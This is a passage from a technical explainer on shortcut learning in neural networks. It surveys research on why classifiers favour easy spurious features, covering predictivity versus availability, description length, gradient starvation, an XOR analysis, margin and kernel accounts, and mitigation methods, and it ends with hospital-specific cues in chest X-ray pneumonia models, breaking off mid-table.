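The order matches the one in which the networks relied on the cues, but there are only four cues, and another measurement gave a slightly different order. In that measurement, the weights of networks that relied on a particular cue were disturbed and the networks were trained again. Reliance on colour survived the largest disturbances, followed by shape, size and orientation. Colour is clearly the easiest of the four cues and orientation the hardest, but the order of shape and size is less certain.

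A feature can also be easy to learn because its signal is strong. The joined images cannot separate the effect of strength from that of simplicity, because the digits have both advantages over the photographs. A simple rule tells a 0 from a 1, and white strokes on a black background stand out more than the difference between a car and a truck. Separating the two effects requires a dataset in which the rule for each feature stays the same and only its strength changes.

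### Varying availability and predictivity separately

Hermann and colleagues built such datasets to test their distinction between predictivity and availability. They start with two hidden numbers for each example, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. Within each class, both are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Their means are yμ_s and yμ_c, so each tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other. Predictivity is the probability that a feature's sign matches the label:

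ρ = P(y = sign(z)) = Φ(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85% corresponds to μ = 1.04.

The model never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and the multipliers α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Hermann and colleagues call this multiplier "amplification" and treat it as one source of availability. Increasing α_s gives the model no more information about the label, because dividing by the same amount would recover the original feature. The best possible classifier is therefore the same for every choice of multipliers. Their other source of availability is nesting, which makes a feature harder to recover by first passing it through several layers of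 a random nonlinear network.

To measure which feature a trained model follows, they test it on a grid of 900 points that covers all combinations of the two hidden numbers. If ŷ is the model's prediction, written as +1 or −1, their measure is equivalent to

reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

A model's shortcut reliance is 1 if it follows only the shortcut feature, −1 if it follows only the core feature, and 0 if it follows both equally. Its shortcut bias is this reliance minus that of the optimal classifier, which is linear discriminant analysis (LDA) because the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

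When the shortcut's predictivity is 85% and the core feature's is 90%, LDA gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight. Its reliance on the grid is about −0.67. A network that followed both features equally would have a reliance of 0 but a shortcut bias of 0.67.

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples at a time and averaged the results over ten runs. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the one with the larger multiplier. When the shortcut's multiplier was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. With a multiplier ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 85%, the bias toward the shortcut grew as the networks became deeper. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased this bias.

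Linear models showed relatively little bias on the same data. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias, whether the units were tanh or ReLU (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), but stacking linear layers was not. Conclusions about feature use drawn from logistic regression may therefore not apply to deep networks, even when both minimise the same loss.

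A theoretical analysis by Hermann and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They approximate a very wide two-layer network by a kernel, a simpler mathematical object, and calculate how sensitive its predictions are to the multiplier of each feature. The two sensitivities are always equal in a linear network, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of αμ, so a high multiplier can make up for low predictivity. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, the shortcut needs a multiplier only 1.24 times as large as the core feature's to make up the difference. The analysis gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it relies on several approximations. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity they study, so the effect may be too small to notice near the threshold.

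The effect also appeared in pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, to classify images of a circle and a square whose colours represented the two features. The network relied too much on the larger object, and when the circle was four times as large as the square, it did so even though the circle was less predictive. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the animal in front of it, so the effect of size could help explain why backgrounds so often become shortcuts.

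Hermann and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds bear on whether networks rely on the background because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to learn. They selected photographs so that the bird had a predictivity of 99% and varied the predictivity of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background indicated different labels fell sharply, much more than an optimal classifier's would. Accuracy on these pictures improved when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its colour.

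This is good evidence that availability contributes to the poor worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. But the optimal classifier in the comparison detects both features perfectly, so the gap reflects everything that makes birds harder to learn than backgrounds, including a shortage of examples.

Which feature a discriminative classifier learns depends on both predictivity and availability, and a large enough difference in availability can outweigh a difference in predictivity. The network learned the noisy linear feature and the amplified shortcut even though each was less predictive than an alternative it could have used. The common claim that a classifier learns whichever feature is most predictive is therefore inaccurate.

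### The cost of a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to measure a rule's simplicity and its accuracy in the same unit. Suppose that someone has the inputs of a dataset but not the labels, and a sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a rule p for predicting the labels and then supply the information needed to correct its errors. The total cost is

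total bits = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and the sum covers all training examples. The second term is the ordinary logistic loss measured in bits. Choosing the rule with the lowest total is called the minimum description length principle, and Marty and colleagues propose that neural networks behave roughly as if they followed it.

The description of the rule costs the same however many examples there are, while the cost of corrections grows with each one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to each answer, the average correction per example is

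−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

A core rule that takes 500 bits to describe and is right 99% of the time needs 0.081 bits per example. It takes 490 more bits to describe than the shortcut but uses 0.388 fewer bits per example, so its total is smaller after about 1,260 examples (490/0.388). With fewer examples, the shortcut has the smaller total, even though it is less accurate.

A more accurate shortcut delays the switch to the core rule. If the shortcut were right 98% of the time, the core rule would save only 0.061 bits per example and would need about 8,080 examples to give the shorter description. If the two rules were equally accurate, the core rule would never give the shorter description. This fits the joined digits and photographs, where using the photograph would lengthen the description without reducing errors.

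The same calculation can also select a rule other than the core rule. Suppose a third rule also uses a complicated cue specific to the places where the photographs were taken. It takes 5,000 bits to describe and is right 99.9% of the time in the training data, so it needs only 0.011 bits of correction per example. The table gives the total number of bits each rule needs.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Core rule | Rule with complicated cue |
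|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 479 | 581 | 5,011 |
| 10,000 | 4,700 | 1,308 | 5,114 |
| 100,000 | 46,910 | 8,579 | 6,141 |

The core rule gives the shortest total description length between about 1,260 and 65,000 examples. With more examples, the rule with the complicated cue gives a shorter one, although it may fail on photographs from elsewhere.

Marty and colleagues tested for both transitions with images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether the digit was below or above 5. The images came from several simulated sources, called environments. Each digit had a colour whose relation to the label depended on the environment. Each image also had a watermark, a small pattern along the right-hand edge, taken from that environment's bank of patterns. In some experiments the watermark strongly predicted the label in the training data, but a network could use it only by memorising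 the patterns.

To estimate L(p) for one feature, they shuffled all the other features, trained networks on increasing numbers of examples, and measured how well each network predicted the next batch of labels. The description length is the total extra loss before the network reaches its final performance. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

When colour competed with digit shape, networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on large ones relied on shape, so more data made them more robust. When shape competed with the watermark, reliance on shape rose until the training sets reached an intermediate size, then fell as the networks learned the watermarks. Beyond that size, more data from the same environments made the networks depend more on a cue that might not hold in a new environment. Marty and colleagues point out that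 limiting the training data can therefore act as regularisation.

They also varied how predictive and how complex the features were. The networks switched to shape earlier when the colour was noisier, and switched away from shape later when the bank of watermarks was larger. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while.

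In these experiments, a feature's availability mattered most when data were scarce, and its predictivity when they were plentiful. The results suggest that a larger dataset can remove a shortcut if the core feature is the most predictive one and is merely hard to learn. But if an unreliable cue improves predictions on the training distribution, more data makes it more worthwhile to learn.

The account uses the measured difference in how fast a network learns colour and shape to predict when colour, the faster feature, will stop dominating, but it does not explain why the network learns colour faster. It also assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, whereas in real tasks a network can combine many partly predictive features. Marty and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their evidence comes from one family of artificial images.

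The noisy linear feature allows a rough check of the theory. It leaves one bit of uncertainty per example for a tenth of the examples, so correcting it over 40,000 examples takes about 4,000 bits. If learning a seven-band rule required fewer extra bits than that, the networks should have switched to it. Shah and colleagues did not measure how many extra bits the rule required, so their result could either fit the theory or contradict it.

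Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can make a complex rule easier to learn, because a pretrained network already contains some of the structure the rule needs. The experiment in which a network began with seven-band features is consistent with this. However, that network also learned the linear feature, so making the complex feature easier to learn did not stop the network from using the simple one.

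### When the simple feature predicts only part of the label

Classifiers do not always ignore complex features. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the simple features predicted the label perfectly or nearly so, so a second feature could add little. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, also joined digits to photographs but used four labels (car, truck, cat and dog). The photograph determined the label, while the digit only narrowed the choice to two. In the training images, for example, a 1 always appeared with a car or a cat.

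Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph. When the digit was 1, the network predicted "car" or "cat" 99.73% of the time, whatever the photograph showed, and used the photograph to choose between the two. It classified 99% of the dog photographs as "cat", the closer of the two classes. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect choice within the pair, the network scored 93.65%.

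The network had therefore learned to use both features in a fixed order, first the digit to narrow the options and then the photograph to choose between them. When Du made the digit alone determine the label, the network followed the digit in 99.24% of cases and made almost no use of the photograph.

Counting bits may explain why the photograph was useful in one case and not in the other. When the digit leaves two equally likely labels, each example still needs one bit of correction, ten times the average for the noisy linear feature. A complex rule that removes most of that uncertainty therefore needs far fewer examples to save more bits than it takes to describe. This explanation goes beyond what Du tested, and Du notes that such a clear hierarchy may be hard to observe outside artificial data.

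The network used the photographs but had not learned them as well as it could have. Its accuracy over all combinations was 49.24%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Du then retrained only the last layer on data without the link between digits and labels, which raised accuracy to 68.12%. Before this retraining, the network could tell vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time. Du suggests that some of the finer information needed to tell a car from a truck, or a cat from a dog, had been lost before it reached the last layer.

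## An XOR rule with a linear shortcut: how training arrives at the easier feature

Networks trained on images that each joined a digit and a photograph learned the digit but never the photograph. The logistic loss explains part of this. As an example's margin m grows, the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) in its gradient falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.018 at a margin of 4. An example that a shortcut already fits that well contributes about 1/28 as much to the gradient as it did at the start, whatever other features it contains.

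For example, take 1,000 photographs of cows and camels in which the animal's shape always indicates the right label and the background does so in 950. At the start every factor is 0.5, so the factors sum to 500. Suppose the model then learns only the background. The background's weight settles at a score of ln(950/50) = 2.94. Each of the 950 majority photographs then has a factor of 0.05 and each of the 50 minority photographs has a factor of 0.95, so each group contributes 47.5 in opposite directions and the two cancel out.

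Both groups push the weight on the animal's shape in the same direction. Their total push is 95, or 19% of its starting value, and half of it comes from only 50 photographs. If the model memorises those 50 individually, they stop holding down the weight on the background. That weight then grows again, and the push from the other 950 photographs falls towards zero.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a general definition. They give each feature i a strength sᵢ, and they write zⱼ* for the fully trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

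dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Making one feature stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the other. This has been proved for two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof covers two classes and a very wide network, whose output is close to a linear function of its weights.

A small experiment shows the effect outside those assumptions. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a vertical line could separate the groups by a narrow margin. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

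Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty of (c/2)·f(x)² to each example's loss, where c is a constant. With c = 0.1, an example's total loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, so using the shortcut to push the majority's margins beyond that increases the loss.

The task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men made up 0.85% of the 162,000 training pictures. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% on the worst group, while a variant of spectral decoupling reached 91.6% on average and 83.2% on the worst group. This variant had four extra settings to tune, two for each class.

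Another of their results is weaker evidence for starvation. On coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reversed at test time, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. But 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so digit shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, while colour predicted 80% to 90% in training. An ordinary classifier could therefore favour colour simply because it was more predictive. The penalised network also learned colour, but with less confidence, so digit shape could outweigh it.

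### The XOR task

Separating availability from predictivity requires a core feature that predicts the label perfectly and a shortcut that doesn't. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse such a case from the first training step to the error on new data. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third number equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction λ. The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

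| First number | Second number | Label | Third number in the majority | Third number in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own. If the first is +1, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and no weighted sum of the two gives the right answer in all four rows. A classifier can use the third number with a single weight, but that number gives the wrong label for a share λ of examples. A classifier that maximised accuracy would use XOR and ignore the third number.

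The network has one hidden layer of p units, called neurons:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts both the input weights wⱼ and the output weights aⱼ, estimating each gradient from a small batch of examples. No example is repeated, so the network can't memorise the minority. Four neurons are enough to compute XOR exactly. Two respond to x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ and have positive output weights, and the other two respond to x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ and have negative ones.

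### The phases of training

All the weights start small and random, so every margin is near 0 and every example has a factor of about 0.5. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the third number takes the same sign as its output weight. A neuron with a positive output weight raises the score, and the third number is usually +1 when the label is +1, so training increases the neuron's weight on that number. If the weight started negative, it soon becomes positive.

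From then on the shortcut grows exponentially, because a larger weight on the third number produces a larger gradient for that weight. The XOR component can also grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses it yet, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d (100 when d is 10,000), ignoring logarithmic terms. This is because it receives a useful gradient only from inputs on which the first two numbers decide whether a neuron switches on, which is rare when there are many other numbers. By the end of this phase, the sign of the network's output on a typical input matches the third number.

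The remaining phase takes up most of training. Majority examples now have margins of about +γ and minority examples about −γ, where γ depends only on the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the shortcut weight w changes at each step by roughly

η · w · (1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)))

where η is the learning rate. With a minority share of 1%, the bracket is 0.49 when γ is 0, 0.11 when γ is 2 and 0.01 when γ is 4. The shortcut keeps growing, but ever more slowly. The XOR component's growth meanwhile shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ), because the majority examples that could have taught the network XOR already have large margins.

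The main theorem is that, at the end of this phase, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as d grows, with a probability that tends to 1. In one of the two regimes the theorem covers, the network has by then seen about d examples, multiplied by a power of log d. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that roughly this many are enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. The third number therefore prevents the network from learning a rule that it could otherwise learn from the same amount of data.

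The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d. The proof follows training until γ reaches about ln(ln d), where the factor for majority examples has fallen to about 1/ln d. If the minority's share were larger than that, its opposing gradient would outweigh the majority's and the shortcut would begin to shrink. Real datasets have a fixed minority share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. It also does not cover training beyond that point.

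### When the minority share stays fixed

LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR when λ is constant and large enough. In simulations with inputs of 100 numbers, the shortcut weights grew exponentially at first and then fell, and around step 500 several neurons began to learn XOR. With the larger minority shares, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly, although some neurons still responded to the third number, the shortcut, while others computed XOR.

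They also analyse a simplified version with a single neuron. The shortcut first settles where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), the same balance as in the cow and camel calculation. The XOR component then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the average gradient left over for the core feature. At λ = 0.05 it is 0.095, which matches the 95 out of 1,000 found earlier. The table applies their formula to a neuron whose XOR weight starts at 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

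| Minority share | Margin from the shortcut | Growth rate of XOR | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.396 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 |

In this version, the core feature always overtakes the shortcut eventually, but this takes about 31 times as long when the minority is a hundred times smaller. If training stopped at time 50, the first network would use XOR and the other two would use the shortcut. The calculation ignores interactions among neurons, and LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a full proof for future work.

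### Why the shortcut can survive longer training

Most developers train on a fixed set of examples, passing through it many times until the model classifies them all correctly. The logistic loss then has no minimum, because scaling up all the weights always lowers it. For a linear classifier, the weights keep growing, but their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This classifier relies more on features with large values, since these can produce the same margin with smaller weights.

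Suppose the core feature equals the label y and the shortcut equals 3y, so both predict the label perfectly. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are 0.1 and 0.3, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1. Nine tenths of the margin comes from the shortcut. If the shortcut reverses in a new example, the margin becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the classifier mislabels it.

This example is too simple to explain Waterbirds, where some training pictures show birds on the "wrong" background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that with only these two features, a single minority example changes the result. The weights must then satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that do are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight.

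When Nagarajan and colleagues attached a two-valued "background colour" to handwritten digits, a maximum-margin classifier did steadily worse on digits with reversed colours as the correlation between colour and label in training rose. They trace such failures to two kinds of imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the data. The geometric imbalance affects even the maximum-margin classifier, and the statistical one affects gradient descent that stops after a finite time.

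The two-feature example leaves out noise. Suppose the single minority example also has a random pattern of size 10 that no other example shares, and the classifier can put a weight on that pattern. The smallest weights are then very different.

| Training data | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Noise weight | Margin on a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minority example | 0.10 | 0.30 | none | −0.80 |
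| One minority example, no noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | none | 1.00 |
| One minority example with its own noise | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.17 | −0.74 |

In the last row, the classifier classifies the majority by the shortcut and the minority example by its noise. Every training margin is 1, but a new minority example has different noise, so the classifier misclassifies it. The squared weights sum to 0.13, compared with 1 for the weights that use only the core feature.

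Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, prove that this happens more generally. They consider a core feature equal to y, a shortcut with values of ±B, and many random features. When B and the number of random features are large enough and the minority is small enough, the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature does, and accuracy on new minority examples is no better than chance. The proof relies on random features adding up within an example but mostly canceling between examples. With 300 of them, giving weight to one example's noise raises that example's margin by about 300 units but changes any other example's margin by only about 17, the square root of 300.

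In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained on 1,000 examples with 300 features, where the shortcut was right 90% of the time. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy. On test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. The final training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck. The classifier also had fewer weights than training examples, so shortcuts of this kind don't require an unusually large model.

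Puli and colleagues argue that a bias towards simple features explains the early part of training, but not why the network fails to learn a better feature later. In their data both features are equally simple, yet the classifier relies more on the one with larger values. They propose losses that encourage equal margins on all examples, since a shortcut gives the majority larger margins than the minority. In their linear task, when there are fewer features than examples, the only weights that produce equal margins use the core feature alone.

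They tested four such losses, including spectral decoupling, on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was between 75.9% and 80.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. These figures are averages of only two runs, and the baseline depends heavily on tuning. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 percentage points. Their best settings gave 72.8%, compared with the 40.4% that Pezeshki and colleagues reported, so part of the improvement from spectral decoupling may be due to a poorly tuned baseline.

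### Larger models

A larger model has more ways to memorise. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how this affects attempts to correct the imbalance between groups by giving rare groups more weight. They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data, which multiplied the loss for each waterbird on land in the Waterbirds dataset by about 86.

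In an experiment on CelebA, the width of a small image network ranged from 1 to 96. The narrowest network got some training examples wrong but reached 74.4% accuracy on the worst group. Networks large enough to fit every training example had better average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%. An experiment on Waterbirds used logistic regression on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations and at most 57.6% with enough combinations to fit the training set perfectly.

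Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A small model can't memorise the rare examples, and their extra weight means that getting them wrong adds heavily to the loss, so it has to find a rule that works for every group. A large model can fit all the examples whichever feature it uses. It has to memorise only the minority if it uses the shortcut, but every example on which the core feature fails if it uses a noisier core feature instead. On artificial data, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority was large and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature. With equal group sizes, larger models did better.

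Without the extra weights, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size, so shrinking the model does not fix the problem by itself. By the maximum-margin argument, the weights fail in large models because multiplying an example's loss by 86 does not change the requirement that its margin be at least 1. The table above would therefore stay the same. Discarding majority examples removes their margin requirements. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on a group-balanced subset of less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small model trained on all the data with weights.

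The core features in their artificial data were noisy, so even the best possible classifier would have used the shortcut to some extent. Availability and predictivity both contribute to those results. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on data like the training data. Puli and colleagues' results are clearer evidence that training can favour a shortcut that adds no information.

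### The kernel account

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the maximum margin is not the only major cause. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so they can use it to split the output into patterns called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. With a squared-error loss, the error remaining on a pattern with eigenvalue κ after time t is proportional to e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the slower pattern still has 63% of its initial error when the faster one has 1%.

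Lim and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for a linear network whose data form clusters, such as landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Patterns that match larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns a shortcut first when the shortcut places most examples in a few large clusters. They also find that, in a small convolutional network on Waterbirds, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues respond mainly to the background.

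Large clusters keep an advantage after training has finished. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin and all have variance σ², a cluster containing a share π of the data receives a weight of size

π / (σ² + π)

With a within-cluster variance of 0.1, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83 and one holding 2.5% gets 0.20. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. The imbalance therefore depends on how much the examples within a cluster vary. It doesn't come from maximising the margin, because a squared-error loss penalises margins that are too large as well as too small.

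Lim and colleagues report that the preference for shortcuts can persist even with spectral decoupling. This is consistent with the proof that equal margins remove the shortcut, because the two results assume different data. In the task of Puli and colleagues, the core feature has the same size in every example, so a classifier can give every example the same margin. Real birds vary, and no weighted sum can produce equal margins for every picture. Training can then only approximate equal margins, which fits the moderate improvements on Waterbirds.

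### Is the core feature absent or unused?

A network that relies on a shortcut may never have learned the core feature, or may have learned it but given it too little weight. To find out which, researchers can freeze the network and train a linear classifier to read a chosen feature from one of its layers. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) did this in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* with a 50-layer network trained on digits joined to photographs. The linear classifier could partly identify the photograph from earlier layers, but that information was much weaker in later ones.

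This is limited evidence that the network had learned anything about cars and trucks. Early layers keep much of the original image, so some of the information would be there even if training had never used it. The later layers matter more because the final decision depends on them, and little information about the photograph remained there.

The XOR theory suggests that whether a network learns the core feature depends on the size of the minority. When the minority share shrinks as the theorem requires, the XOR component stays close to its small random starting value, so the core feature is effectively absent. In the simulations with a larger, constant share, some neurons compute XOR and others compute the shortcut. Between these extremes, whether a developer finds the core feature depends on when training stops.

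### Retraining the last layer, and training twice

Deep Feature Reweighting, proposed by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues in 2022, works only if the core feature is already present in the trained network. The method retrains only the network's last layer, using data in which the groups are balanced. The background no longer predicts the label in such data, so giving it weight does not help the new last layer classify examples. Kirichenko and colleagues say in their paper's title that last-layer retraining "is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations".

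LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that their simulations support this method's assumption, because a new last layer could give more weight to the neurons that compute XOR and less to the others. The same theory implies that if the minority was so small that no neuron learned XOR, the last layer has almost nothing useful to reweight, and the earlier layers need training too. This may be less of a problem for networks that start from pretrained weights, since they may already contain features for recognising birds. The theory does not cover those networks, because the XOR network starts from random weights.

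Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, depends on the order of learning instead. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. No one has to label the groups in the training data. The method works if the first model has learned the shortcut but not yet the core feature, since its mistakes then identify the minority.

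With the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, a first model that used only the background would misclassify the 50 minority photographs. If each of these counts 20 times in the second round, together they count as 1,000 photographs, against 950 for the majority, and the background no longer helps. If training stopped before the first model had learned anything, it would misclassify a random half of the photographs, about 475 from the majority and 25 from the minority. With extra weight on those, the background would still predict the right class 95% of the time.

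LaBonte and Muthukumar's first two phases therefore set a minimum length for the first round of training. The maximum-margin results suggest a maximum as well, because a model that trains long enough to memorise the minority makes no mistakes on it. The second model can memorise too, which would cancel the effect of the extra weights, as memorisation did in the large models of Sagawa and colleagues.

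Developers usually choose the stopping point with a validation set that has group labels. When Puli and colleagues reran Just Train Twice this way, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. On Waterbirds it made almost no difference (71.7% against 70.8%). When they instead chose the settings without group labels, using accuracy averaged over the two classes, it did worse than ordinary training on CivilComments (53.4% against 60.7%). Puli and colleagues were testing a competing method, so they may have tuned Just Train Twice less thoroughly than its inventors would have.

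## Chest X-rays and hospital markings: why a predictive feature need not be the causal one

Researchers deliberately added the shortcut to the data in the joined-digit and XOR experiments. Medical images contain unintended shortcuts because hospitals differ in both the patients they see and how they produce X-rays.

### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121, a neural network with about seven million weights, on X-rays from Mount Sinai, from the NIH or from both,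 and tested it on X-rays from patients who were not in the training data.

They scored the networks by AUC, which here means the area under the ROC curve, not the precision-recall curve used for the joined images. This AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Training X-rays | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
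|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone. Its advantage on the pooled set came from comparing patients at Mount Sinai with patients at the NIH, where the hospital alone is enough to guess who is more likely to have pneumonia. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

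A separate network correctly identified the hospital from the image for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

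To test whether networks exploit this information, the researchers built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
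| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. For the most unequal dataset, in the top row, predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.76, so the network must also have used other information.

The evidence of harm elsewhere is weaker. All four unequal datasets led to a lower AUC in Indiana than the balanced one, but the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence intervals overlap. In the earlier comparison, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana. The study does clearly show that the AUC of 0.931 greatly overstated how well that network could detect pneumonia.

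### A rule that reads only the hospital's token

Suppose hospital A treats many seriously ill inpatients and hospital B mostly sees outpatients. Pneumonia is present in 80% of A's X-rays and 10% of B's, and a dataset contains equal numbers from each. Technicians at A mark their X-rays with a round token, and those at B use a square one. A rule that predicts pneumonia for round tokens and no pneumonia for square ones is right for 80% of A's X-rays and 90% of B's, or 85% overall.

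Suppose also that the lungs' appearance indicates the right diagnosis for 85% of ill patients and 85% of healthy patients at both hospitals. A classifier that uses both features adds their log odds. A round token contributes ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, a square one contributes ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20, and the lungs contribute +1.73 if they look ill or −1.73 if they look healthy. The best classifier therefore classifies patients at A by their lungs but classifies every patient at B as healthy.

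| Rule | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Accuracy overall | Overall, if A and B exchanged disease rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
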